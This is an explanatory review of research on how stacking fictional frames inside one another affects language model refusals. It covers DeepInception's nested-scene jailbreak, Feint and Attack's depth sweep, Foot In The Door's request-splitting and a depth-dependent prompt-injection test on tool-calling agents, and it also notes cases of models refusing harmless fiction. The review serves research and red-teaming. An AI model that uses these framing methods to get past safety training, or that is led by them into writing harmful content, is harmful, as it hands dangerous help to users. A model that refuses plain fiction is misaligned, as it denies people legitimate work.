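# How the depth of nested fiction affects language model safety behaviour: the measured evidence

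## What nesting depth is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request. The companies behind the best-known models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for working instructions to injure people. Users sometimes place a request inside a fictional frame, which can be a story, a game, a role or a simulation. A frame can contain another frame, as when a character in a story begins to tell a story of her own. Nesting depth is the number of frames, one inside another, that surround a request, so a plain request has depth zero.

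Nested fiction places one story inside another. In *Frankenstein*, an explorer's letters contain Victor Frankenstein's account of his life, which in turn contains the creature's account. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether a model's refusals and stated values keep weakening with each added layer, weaken and then level off, or weaken and then recover. Few experiments vary the depth directly. Most compare a framed request with a plain one, which tests the effect of the frame but not of its depth.

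### One question at three depths

Suppose a cinema chain instructs its assistant not to reveal how a new film ends. A customer who asks for the ending directly makes a request of depth zero. At depth one, a customer asks for a short story in which an usher tells her sister the ending. At depth two, the usher in the story makes up a tale about a lighthouse keeper, who tells his daughter how the film ends. A full answer reveals the ending to the customer at every depth. Revealing it does little harm, and the rule comes from an instruction rather than safety training, but the requests have the same structure as those in the experiments.

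Stacking frames is one of several other changes to a request that look like added depth. A customer might write that this is a quiz, that the assistant is playing a retired critic, and that the reply should be a radio play. All three frames apply to the question, but none lies inside another. A study that adds frames in this way tests the effect of the number of frames, which may or may not be similar to the effect of depth.

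Extra conversation turns are also distinct from nesting depth. A customer who chats about the film's director before asking for the ending is still at depth zero. But turns have their own effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one. One control condition opened with a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the model answered. This lowered compliance with the next request on all nine models, by 17.8 percentage points in the pooled estimate. The requests were for blunt opinions about kinds of institution and involved no fiction, so the figure does not carry over to stories. Still, the result shows that an experiment that adds one layer per message changes two things that may affect compliance, depth and the number of turns.

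A request can get longer without nesting any deeper, as when a customer describes the cinema's foyer for three hundred words before asking. But a story within a story nearly always takes more words to request than a single story, so depth and length rise together unless the experimenter pads the shallower requests to match.

The depth that a prompt asks for may also differ from the depth of the answer. Requested depth is the number of layers the prompt asks for, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) stated explicitly in *DeepInception*, an early experiment with nested scenes. Realised depth is the number of layers the answer keeps separate. If the usher starts her tale about the lighthouse keeper but two sentences later tells her sister the ending herself, the requested depth is two and the realised depth is one. Human authors also merge layers this way, and narrative theorists call an inner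 story pseudo-diegetic when its embedding is no longer visible and it reads like part of the outer story. This matters in a safety experiment because if a model reduces every request for three or more layers to two, its results will stop changing after depth two for a reason unrelated to safety.

### How training produces refusals

Developers teach refusal mostly by showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, then rewarding it for responding in the right way to new ones. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's traditional goal as a model that either answers in full or declines, depending on the user's apparent intent. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers), received two wordings of a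 technical question about igniting fireworks material. It gave a full answer to the wording that showed no clear ill intent and refused the slightly more suspicious one, although both asked for the same figures.

A simple model of the problem appears in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026). It treats a prompt *x* as carrying two signals,

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x),

where the first term is what the prompt means and the second is its surface wording. The split is a way of thinking about training and makes no claim that a network stores the two separately. Refusals in training data tend to follow a template, and the model comes to associate them with words that often appear in harmful prompts. A harmless prompt that happens to contain those words can then draw a refusal. Fiction raises the opposite worry. A frame can change nearly all of the surface and leave untouched what the request would have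 the model hand over.

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may still represent them as harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on a customer's harmless data. In 84 of 138 cases, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points, yet simple classifiers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activations. The experiment used no fictional frames, but its results are a reason not to treat an answer given inside a story as proof that the story hid the harm.

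Yuan and colleagues propose judging the model's output instead of the user's intent. Their reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A model trained this way can answer in general terms instead of answering fully or declining. In a controlled comparison, the method made answers safer on dual-use requests, those with both legitimate and harmful applications, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. Such a model may write the story but leave out the dangerous detail, which complicates counting refusals.

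### Why fiction is a hard case

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved fiction, including original stories, role-play and fan fiction. Heavy users account for much of the fiction, and the people in the dataset had volunteered their conversations, so the share among ordinary users could be quite different. The count also does not separate legitimate stories from pretexts. It does show that fictional framing is common, so the framing is a weak sign of bad intent and refusing all fiction would be unreasonable.

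Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists refusing to engage with clear fiction among the signs of overcaution. It also acknowledges that some people use creative work as a shield, and leaves the model to judge how to weigh these concerns. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) is firmer about detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities, which it rules out in any context. It treats disguised content, such as text in cipher or another language, as if the model had given it openly. It does not name fiction as a disguise, but the same reasoning seems to cover it.

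The key difference is whether an answer still works outside the story. A bread recipe that a baker recites in a novel works as well as one from a cookbook, but a villain's boast that he can bake gives the reader nothing to use. Jordan draws a similar line between operational answers, such as a procedure or script that someone could act on, and inert ones, which only give an opinion or explanation. Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that models had sometimes refused and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model then answered all four times it was asked. The prompts were harmless or controversial, not plainly harmful, and none of them tested a story. Still, the result suggests that refusal can depend on what the answer would give the user, and to that extent, putting a usable answer inside a story should not affect whether the model refuses.

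The framing of a request can strongly affect whether a model refuses it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares twelve task frames, such as replying to a text or tagging its parts of speech, and reports that the same content is refused in some frames but not in others. In *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, average refusal across 80 claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. The seven framings changed refusal far more, and one reduced it to nearly zero on all four models. Those framings changed the role, output format, named target and stated purpose together, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Both results concern the presence of a frame and don't show whether nesting depth has an effect.

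### What to count

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The simplest way to identify refusals is phrase matching. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), for example, labels a response as a refusal if it begins with one of a few stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method can overcount or undercount refusals. Jordan compared it with two judge models on 7,664 test prompts. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against a judged 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone, phrase matching gave 7.0%, against a judged 11.5%. Fiction can cause further errors, because a character may say "I'm sorry, I cannot tell you" and then reveal the information later in the story.

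Studies of jailbreaks, meaning prompts built to get around safety training, usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful. Some studies count an attempt as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase (keyword matching), while others require a judge model to find that the answer meets the harmful request. The two methods can give very different rates, because an answer can contain no refusal phrase and still be useless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used both methods to score requests in languages with little training data on three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The mean success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% by a judge.

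Judges also disagree with one another, and not always by the same amount. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak test in which a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. The two judges therefore disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. So a success rate at depth one from one paper can't be combined with a rate at depth three from another to show the effect of depth. Even within a single study, the judge has to be equally reliable at every depth, and it may not be, because a long answer with several narrators is harder to read than a short one.

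Harmful compliance is the stricter measure. It counts only answers that a judge finds to give real help with the harmful request. Because many answers fall between refusal and full help, Jordan's judges label each one as complied, partial, refused or a request for clarification. An answer counts as compliance only if two judges from companies other than the tested model's agree on that label. Where the two agreed, their verdict matched a human reader's in 91% of cases, in a sample weighted towards difficult responses. Some answers neither refuse nor deliver what the prompt asked for, so the on-target rate measures the share of non-refusals that do deliver it.

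Value adherence is broader than any of these measures and harder to assess. It is the extent to which a model keeps acting on and stating its usual values inside a frame, even when no harmful request is at stake. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude a persona with another name and personality, but not one that abandons its principles. Anthropic also distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view. A cruel line from a fictional character is performative, so it is little evidence of the model's values. Researchers need other evidence, such as what the model does through the story or how it answers a sincere question partway through.

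*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sorts a model's statements about itself into assertions, denials and other kinds, with 250 samples for each condition. Before any instruction training, the model produced 75 assertions without a frame and 60 inside a fictional one. The finished version produced 20 without a frame and 56 inside a fictional one. Training seems to have changed how the model describes itself when asked plainly, but to have had little effect on its assertions in fiction. The gap between the finished version's two counts is a sizeable effect of one frame, but it doesn't show whether a second frame inside the first would add anything.

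A refusal may come from a separate program that the provider runs to screen inputs or outputs, rather than from the model itself. Jordan distinguishes three layers: an input classifier that stops a request before or during generation, the model's own written refusal, and an output filter that acts after generation. Metadata from the providers' interfaces, such as stop reasons and error codes, shows which layer acted. On the 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, the input classifier stopped Claude Opus 5 794 times and the model itself wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refusals a customer would have seen came from the classifier. Input classifiers blocked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol 146 times and two Gemini models 38 and 19 times, but never blocked Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

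A classifier might flag an elaborate nested prompt that the model would have answered, or pass one that the model would have refused. An experiment that records both classifier blocks and model refusals as "refused" measures the behaviour of the whole product. A regulator may care about that, but it cannot show how the model itself responds to depth.

### Three possible curves

Jordan calls a refusal score "one point of a context-dependent function". A depth curve shows one slice of that function by plotting a safety measure against nesting depth, with everything else held as constant as possible. The curve could take three shapes. It could fall steadily, with each layer reducing safety about as much as the one before. It could level off, with the first frame or two causing most of the drop and later ones adding little. Or it could fall and then rise again, perhaps because so contrived a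 structure becomes a warning sign in itself. The table gives invented refusal rates, in per cent, for each shape.

| Nesting depth | Steady fall | Levelling off | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 64 | 88 |

In each of the first two rows, the values are the same across columns. An experiment that compares only a plain request with a framed one covers just those two rows, so it would find a 20-point drop but could not show which column applies. Testing more single-layer stories does not help, because each is another measurement at depth one. Telling the curves apart requires at least three depths.

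With three, a little arithmetic separates them. Write R(d) for the refusal rate at depth d, and compute

R(0) − 2R(1) + R(2).

The result is zero if the fall is steady, and positive if the fall slows or reverses. In the table, the results are 0, 15 and 30. A positive result indicates a recovery if R(2) is above R(1), and otherwise only a flattening curve.

With a different set of 100 requests at each depth, the standard error of that sum is about 11 points for the levelling-off column, so a true value of 15 could easily be indistinguishable from zero. With roughly 200 requests per depth, 15 would be two standard errors from zero. Using the same requests at every depth usually reduces the standard error, because differences between requests then largely cancel.

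The measured effect also depends on the number of attempts. Jordan put refused harmless prompts to the same model four more times, and between 1.9% and 15.0% of them, depending on the model, received a mixture of answers and refusals. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, and the judged success rate reached 50%. If researchers allow more attempts at deeper nesting levels and count any success, sampling alone will make safety appear to fall with depth.

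At least three depths are needed to see the shape of the curve, and even three can mislead. If recovery begins at depth four, results that stop at depth three will look like levelling off. If a model already refuses almost nothing at depth one, its curve will be flat whatever the extra layers do, because its refusal rate has no room to fall further. The choice of measure can also change the shape. When a model loses track of a deeply nested task, harmful compliance falls, which looks like recovery even though the refusal rate may not have changed.

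## From one layer to five: the 2023 nested-scene experiments

The earliest measurements of depth come from DeepInception, a jailbreak method that Li and colleagues first described in November 2023. They revised the paper several times, changing the scoring, and presented it in December 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

DeepInception puts a harmful request inside nested stories, with five layers by default. The idea came from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants were willing to give another person apparently dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. Li and colleagues cast the user as the experimenter and the model as the participant. They suggest that a chain of indirect instructions can lead to a state they call self-losing, in which the model stops taking account of the harm in what it writes.

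### Models, requests and scores

The main tests covered three open-weight models with about seven billion parameters each (Falcon, Vicuna and Llama-2) and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five are now several generations old. Li and colleagues removed some repeats from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, misinformation and discrimination, then drew 50 requests at random.

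DeepInception mainly compares its method with other jailbreaks, such as PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request over several rounds. The method scored higher than PAIR on all five models, but this comparison does not measure the effect of depth, because PAIR is not a shallower version of the same story.

In the early versions of the paper, people rated each answer from 0 (no harmful content) to 5 (severe harm). The "jailbreak success rate" was the average rating as a percentage of five, so it measured average severity rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. A rate of 40% could mean that two in five answers were rated 5 and the rest 0, or that every answer was rated 2.

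Li and colleagues chose human raters because they had found model judges unreliable. They argued that a model that can be fooled by a jailbreak may not be a suitable judge of the answers the jailbreak produces. The latest version of the paper nevertheless uses a 2023 version of GPT-4 as its main judge, scoring answers from 1 to 5, even though GPT-4 is also one of the models tested.

### Adding layers

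One experiment tested depth directly by varying the number of layers the prompt asked for. In the main text, Li and colleagues report that harmfulness rose as the number went from one to five, and that a model asked for too many layers sometimes lost the original target. The main text gives no figures for the increase, but an appendix to one revision gives average harmfulness ratings, as percentages of the maximum, for three models, including a much larger version of Falcon.

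| Model | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44 | 60 | 60 |
| Falcon-180B | 32 | 36 | 48 |

Only Falcon-180B's score keeps rising from one layer to five. Vicuna's reaches its five-layer value by the third layer, and Falcon-7B's is the same at five layers as at one. Taken at face value, the scores show that Falcon-180B keeps losing safety as layers are added, Vicuna's loss levels off, and Falcon-7B recovers.

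The test is probably too small to support that reading. Every figure in the table is a multiple of four, which would happen if five requests were each rated out of five, since each of the 25 available points would be worth 4%. If there were only five requests, a single answer rated 5 instead of 1 would account for the whole rise in Vicuna's score, or in Falcon-180B's. Falcon-7B's score would have risen by two points and then fallen by two.

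Answer length may also have differed between the models. For Falcon-180B, Li and colleagues raised the limit on answers from 64 tokens (pieces of words) to 1,024 to see complete responses. If the lower limit still applied to the smaller models, their stories would have stopped after a few sentences, with little chance of reaching the five layers the prompt asked for.

The sweep also starts at one layer, so it cannot show whether the first frame has a larger or smaller effect than later ones. It continues to ten layers, which offers some evidence on whether models at that depth start refusing again or lose track of the task.

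These figures all refer to requested depth, and the published transcripts suggest that realised depth could be quite different. In one, a GPT-4 model that accepts images received a picture of a weapon and a nested prompt about building something similar. The characters in the outermost story decided to make a harmless decoy. One of them created an inner story whose characters looked for the decoy's materials. In the stories inside that one, other groups assembled and tested it. Each layer had its own heading and cast, but together they read like successive stages of one project. In another transcript, GPT-4o wrote out some of the inner scenes and replaced others with a note to repeat the pattern.

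The published answers also number the story layers from zero, the outermost, to five, which makes six levels. "One layer" in the table may therefore mean a nesting depth of two. That would not affect the comparison between columns, but it would matter to anyone comparing these results with another study's.

An answer that no longer addresses the target scores as low as a refusal, so a lower score at greater depth would not necessarily mean that the model had become more cautious.

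### Scene alone, layers alone, and both

Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of prompt on Falcon and Vicuna: prompts that used different scenes without extra layers, prompts that used several layers in the same scene, and prompts that did both. The combination gave the highest scores. This is some evidence that layers add something beyond the story's setting, at least on these two models.

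A later version of the experiment added a plain request for comparison and collected three responses to each prompt. The plain request scored lowest. A scene alone raised the score somewhat, layers raised it further, and the full prompt scored highest. This is the paper's closest comparison of no frame, one frame and several. The paper gives the order of the results but not their values, so readers cannot tell whether the first frame accounted for most of the increase.

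Li and colleagues' labels for these groups do not match nesting depth. They label both the plain request and the request with a scene "direct", although a request inside a scene is already at depth one. They call the combination of scene and layers "indirect" and the full prompt "nested". But the combination already contains the layers, so the further increase with the full prompt probably comes from its other instructions rather than greater depth.

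Adding characters also generally raised the scores. Li and colleagues treat extra characters as a special case of extra layers, because both divide the task among more participants. But adding characters to a story does not add a level of nesting. If characters and layers have similar effects, the number of parts in the story may matter more than how deeply they are nested. Length may also matter, since the experiment did not hold it constant.

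### Why 20% can mean no harm

The scores in the latest version look much higher than the human ratings, partly because even a harmless answer scores 1 on the 1-to-5 scale, which becomes 20%. The appendix describes the scale but gives no formula for converting scores to percentages, so the 20% minimum is inferred from the results.

The results for two Claude 3 models support the reading that 20% is the minimum score. Li and colleagues tried PAIR and another rival attack on both models, and all four scores were exactly 20.0%. This is what we would expect if every answer scored the minimum, but it would be a strange coincidence if 20% meant partial success. The main results also fit a five-point scale. Fifty answers scored out of five have a maximum of 250 points, so the percentages should move in steps of 0.4 percentage points. Llama-2's 42.8%, for example, is 107 points out of 250.

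The table for a test in which direct requests follow the story contains several scores of zero and one of 19.6%, all below the scale's minimum. For 50 answers, 19.6% is one point short of the minimum total, so perhaps one answer received no score. The zeros may be left over from the human-rated version of the same table, which had several. Neither explanation is certain, and the zeros are best left out of any comparison.

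If the floor is 20%, a printed score *x* is twenty times the average judge score, and the average's position between the minimum and the maximum is

(*x* − 20) / 80.

This gives a score of 0 when every answer is harmless and 1 when every answer is as harmful as possible. The next table shows these scores for the AdvBench and Claude results, along with the earlier human ratings where they exist. The human scale starts at zero, so it needs no adjustment.

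| Model | Printed score (%) | Rescaled (%) | Human rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 71.2 | 64.0 | 48.8 |
| Falcon | 69.6 | 62.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama-2 | 42.8 | 28.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4 | 41.6 | 27.0 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.6 | 24.5 | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22.0 | 2.5 | – |

The human raters and the GPT-4 judge ranked the first four models in the same order but gave them different scores. Even after rescaling, the judge's score for GPT-4 is more than twice the human score, while its score for Llama-2 is lower than the human score. The answers they scored may come from different runs, so the judge may not be the cause of these differences. Still, the order of the models seems more reliable than any individual score.

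Rescaling makes the biggest difference where the printed score is close to 20%. Claude 3 Sonnet's 22.0% is an average score of 1.1 out of 5, although it could be mistaken for a success rate.

The latest version of the paper also reports results on a second benchmark. There, GPT-4o's printed score was 22.8%, which becomes 3.5%. One answer in 29 with the maximum score would be enough to produce it if all the others were harmless. Llama-3 also scored close to the floor. So the fixed five-layer prompt had almost no effect on this benchmark. (The paper also has a variant called AutoInception, which uses a second model to carry out the attack, and these figures do not describe it.)

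This seriously limits how far the AdvBench results generalize. A nested story that produces a good deal of harmful content with one set of requests and older models may produce almost none with another set and newer models. The requests may not be the only reason for the difference, because GPT-4o and Llama-3 are both newer than the models in the main AdvBench tests. The second benchmark also doesn't measure the effect of depth, because it used the same number of layers throughout, so a one-layer story might have done equally badly, or better.

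### When the story stops

If nested fiction changes a model's general willingness to cause harm, some of the change should remain after the fiction ends. Li and colleagues tested this by sending the nested prompt and then, in the same conversation, several requests from AdvBench with no story around them. They expected models to refuse such requests normally.

Without the story, Vicuna's printed score from the GPT-4 judge fell from 71.2% to 45.0%, and GPT-4's fell from 41.6% to 28.3%. Rescaled, the scores fell from 64% to 31% and from 27% to 10%. Falcon's score rose slightly. Removing the story therefore eliminated most of the effect on GPT-4 and about half of the effect on Vicuna.

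The human ratings in earlier versions show a sharper difference between models. The first column of figures below gives the average harmfulness of answers to the nested prompt, and the other two give the scores with two and five direct requests added.

| Model | Nested prompt (%) | Two direct requests (%) | Five direct requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 37.6 | 66.8 | 50.0 |
| Vicuna | 48.8 | 22.8 | 12.3 |
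| Llama-2 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Llama-2 and the two OpenAI models, nothing carried over to the direct requests. Vicuna's score declined as those requests continued. Falcon is the exception, but its results are hard to interpret without knowing how often it answered the same requests in a new conversation, because a model with weak safety training may comply with many of them anyway.

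The comparison with PAIR partly fills this gap. When two direct requests followed a PAIR attack, Falcon scored 20.5% and Vicuna 12.0%, well below their scores after DeepInception. The nested story seems to have left these two models more compliant than PAIR did. But it had also produced more harmful text before the direct requests, and language models tend to continue in the manner of the conversation so far. Testing direct requests after a harmless nested story would have helped separate the effect of the fiction from that of the harmful text.

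In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues followed the first answer with general questions about what the characters had produced. GPT-4's human-rated score was 16.0% on the nested prompt alone, 36.0% with one follow-up question and 42.7% with three. Vicuna's rose from 28.0% to 52.0%. The follow-up questions added turns but no layers, so harmfulness can increase a good deal without deeper nesting. The requests were again few, and they differed from those in the direct-request test, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

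### The effect of a reminder

Li and colleagues also tested two defences that add text to the conversation. One, called self-reminder, is a short instruction telling the model to respond responsibly. With GPT-4 as the judge, it brought the scores of both Llama-2 and GPT-4 close to the 20% floor. In the human ratings, Llama-2's score also fell, from 36.4% to 0.1%, as did GPT-4's, from 11.2% to 0.8%, and GPT-3.5's, from 23.2% to 0.8%. The reminder had much less effect on Vicuna, whose score fell from 48.8% to 41.2%, and Falcon, whose score fell from 37.6% to 27.2%.

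All these tests used nested scenes. When asked for five layers, Llama-2 produced a substantial amount of harmful output without the reminder and almost none with it. A single score for a model's vulnerability at depth five would therefore depend heavily on the instructions that accompany the prompt.

The other defence, in-context defence, places an example of a harmful request and a refusal before the user's message. It reduced the human-rated scores of Falcon and Llama-2 to zero, and Vicuna's to 31.6%. But in the published examples, Llama-2 with this defence also refused a plain request for a science fiction story, and refused the nested story after Li and colleagues had removed the harmful request. At least in these cases, the model was refusing fiction in general, so its low score is not evidence that it could detect the harm inside the layers.

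The same could be true of the self-reminder. To rule this out, an experiment would need to add the reminder to requests for harmless nested stories and check whether the model still wrote them.

### Does "self-losing" explain the results?

Li and colleagues give two explanations of why nesting works. One is that the layers conceal the harmful request, so the model does not recognise it. The other, by analogy with Milgram's experiments, is that the model gives up responsibility and obeys. These explanations differ because Milgram's participants could see that the shocks were supposed to be dangerous, and many continued anyway. A participant unaware of the danger would not have been showing that kind of obedience.

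The paper also states the idea as an equation. Let *X* be the harmful request, *X′* the nested framing, *H′* the story that the model writes and *H* the harmful content. Then

p(*H′*, *H* | *X′*, *X*) = p(*H* | *H′*, *X*, *X′*) · p(*H′* | *X*, *X′*).

The left side is the probability that the model writes both the story and the harmful content. The right side multiplies the probability that it writes the story by the probability that it then includes the harmful content. This is the ordinary rule for joint probabilities and holds for any two pieces of text. Li and colleagues' substantive claim is that the model becomes likely to include the harmful content once it has written a suitable story, and they support this by appeal to Milgram.

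Under the equation, harmfulness could rise, level off or fall as layers are added, depending on how depth affects the chance that the model completes the story and the chance that a completed story contains harmful content. The model has to write every layer successfully, so each added layer multiplies the chance of completion by a factor no greater than 1. If it manages each layer with probability 0.9, for example, it completes a one-layer story 90% of the time and a five-layer story about 59% of the time. Five layers would then produce more harm than one only if the chance of harmful content in a completed story rose by more than half.

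The reminder results fit poorly with the idea that the layers hid the harm from Llama-2. Reminding the model to be responsible removed nearly all the harmful content, although the reminder added no information about the request. If the layers had hidden the harm, the reminder should have made little difference. Llama-2 could apparently detect the harm when reminded to be responsible, unless it was just refusing nested stories.

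Obedience fits the reminder results better. A model that has stopped considering harm might consider it again when told to, much as a participant in an obedience experiment might stop obeying if someone spoke up. But self-losing is supposed to be a state that the nested story induces and that continues afterwards, and the direct requests offer little support for that. In the human ratings, this lasting state appears only on Falcon and Vicuna, the two models on which the reminder also had little effect. Weak safety training would explain both findings without such a state.

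A simpler explanation for most of the results is that the instruction to write the story competes with the model's training to refuse. The story has its effect mainly while it is in place, and the outcome depends on the strength of the safety training and on what other instructions are present. Under this explanation, each additional layer could make the model more likely to comply, but it need not, and the layer experiment was too small to show whether it does.

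Harmfulness scores don't show whether a model missed the harm or noticed it and continued, because the answer is the same either way. Later tests of the same prompts on reasoning models offer more direct evidence, since a model may mention the harm in its reasoning before it answers.

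## Beyond five layers: whether refusal returns or the model loses the task

The published averages from the nested-scene experiments stop at five layers. *Feint and Attack* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports success rates for one to ten layers on a single model, Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4o judging whether each attempt succeeded. The success rate rose sharply between one layer and three, levelled off, and then began to fall as more layers were added. The paper plots this curve but gives no values for it.

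On this measure, safety falls, flattens and then partly recovers. But the layers are nested tasks, each depending on the output of the one before, and not all of them are fictions. A customer could ask the cinema's assistant to design a poster, write a slogan for it and translate the slogan into French, which would be three dependent tasks with no story. A model may handle such a chain differently from a story within a story, where it has to keep several narrators apart.

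Pu and colleagues also chose their prompts by automated search, so their three-layer and ten-layer prompts could differ in wording, subject and length as well as depth. If the search is less likely to find good prompts at ten layers than at three, success will fall for a reason that has little to do with how the model responds to depth.

The flat stretch may be a ceiling effect. The full method had a judged success rate of 97.5% on Llama-2-7B, so if the sweep used the same set-up, a fourth or fifth layer could add almost nothing. Without repeated attempts, the rate was 43.9%. When Pu and colleagues removed the nested tasks, judged success fell to zero on all five models they tested. That gives a rough value for depth zero, although removing the tasks probably also removed other changes to the wording.

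They propose that the rise occurs because extra tasks spread the model's attention over more of the prompt, leaving less for the words that would normally trigger a refusal. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each word of the prompt influences the next word of the answer. They measure the spread by its entropy, which is higher when attention is more even. They suggest that the fall occurs because too many layers add noise and redundancy, which raises entropy and obscures the request.

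Higher entropy therefore explains both the rise and the fall. Both claims could be true, since a little dispersion might keep a request from triggering the model's safety training and a lot might keep the model from recognising the request at all. But the explanation does not predict where one effect gives way to the other. The explanation and Li and colleagues' remark that a model may forget the target both fit a lost task better than a renewed refusal. The sweep cannot test the explanation because it reports no refusal rate at any depth.

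### Splitting a request

Wang, Xie and colleagues (February 2024), in *Foot In The Door*, found no such fall in the success rate, which rose with each added layer, from one to three. But a layer in that experiment is a round of splitting, in which the method divides a refused request into smaller requests and makes them one after another in the same conversation.

If the cinema's assistant refuses to write the scene in which the usher reveals the ending, a user could split the request by asking for parts of the scene in separate messages. Splitting a part again would add messages, but every part would still belong to the same story, so the nesting depth would stay at one.

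The design also makes a rising curve more likely. The method splits a request only when the model refuses or the last request in the series fails, so a conversation that succeeds without a refusal after the first split is the same whether the limit is one level or three. Raising the limit mainly affects conversations that have already had a refusal or failure, giving them more messages and more chances to succeed.

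Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to gradual escalation. They compare it with the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. Escalation may explain part of the rise, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra attempts, and neither is an effect of nesting depth. Three levels would also be too few to reveal a fall like the one in Pu and colleagues' sweep, which occurred at a greater depth.

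### Does lower success mean more refusals?

It is tempting to read the fall at great depth as a sign that the model has become cautious again. The argument would be:

1. At great depth, the attack success rate falls.
2. The success rate falls only if the model refuses more often.
3. So at great depth, the model refuses more often.

The second premise is false, because a model can accept the request and still fail to deliver the harmful content, for example by writing only the outer story. The conclusion does follow from the premises, and Pu and colleagues' sweep gives the first premise some support, at least for one model.

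*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) provides a counterexample, though for a different kind of depth. It tested GPT-4o-mini as an agent, a model that carries out a task by calling software tools. One tool's output contained a planted instruction, and depth was the number of tool calls the agent had to make before seeing it. There were 20 runs at each depth.

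| Tool calls needed | Followed the instruction | Resisted it | Never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate fell from 60% to zero, but the number of runs in which the agent resisted also fell, from six to one. Most of the decline came from agents that finished their work without seeing the instruction. Among those that did see it, the share that resisted rose from a third to 100%, but only one agent saw it at depth five. The paper attributes the rise to selection, because tasks that need four or five calls differ from the rest.

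This experiment used no fiction, so it doesn't measure how often nested stories fail in the same way. It does show that a success rate can drop to zero without any increase in refusals.

### Two ways to get the same curve

Harmful compliance at depth *d* is the product of two rates:

H(*d*) = N(*d*) × Q(*d*).

N(*d*) is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, so the refusal rate is 1 − N(*d*). Q(*d*), the on-target rate, is the share of non-refusals that deliver what was asked. The next table gives invented values for two models whose harmful compliance is the same to two decimal places at every depth.

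| Nesting depth | H, both models | N, model A | Q, model A | N, model B | Q, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.8 |

Model A's refusal rate falls with every layer, from 70% to 25%. Harm still peaks at depth two, because after that Q falls faster than N rises. Model B's refusal rate drops to 40% at depth two and then climbs to 81%. An experiment that measured only harmful compliance could not distinguish the two models.

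Harm falls whenever Q shrinks by a larger factor than N grows. Between depths two and three, model A's N is multiplied by 1.17 and its Q by 0.63, so H is multiplied by 0.73. N also cannot exceed 100%. Once a model answers 70% of requests, losing its remaining refusals could raise harm by at most 43%, and any fall in Q of more than 30% would outweigh that.

The difference between the models would show up in harmful compliance if their successors followed complicated stories better. Suppose each successor kept its predecessor's refusal rate at depth four but had an on-target rate of 0.9. Harmful compliance would rise from 0.15 to 0.68 for A's successor, but only to 0.17 for B's. If harmful compliance is low at great depth because models get confused, it may rise as models improve.

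Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the two rates separately, using questions with checkable answers. In most tests, they first made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and recorded how often the model answered and how often its answers were correct. Correctness is a stricter standard than being on target, since a wrong answer may still be an attempt at the right question.

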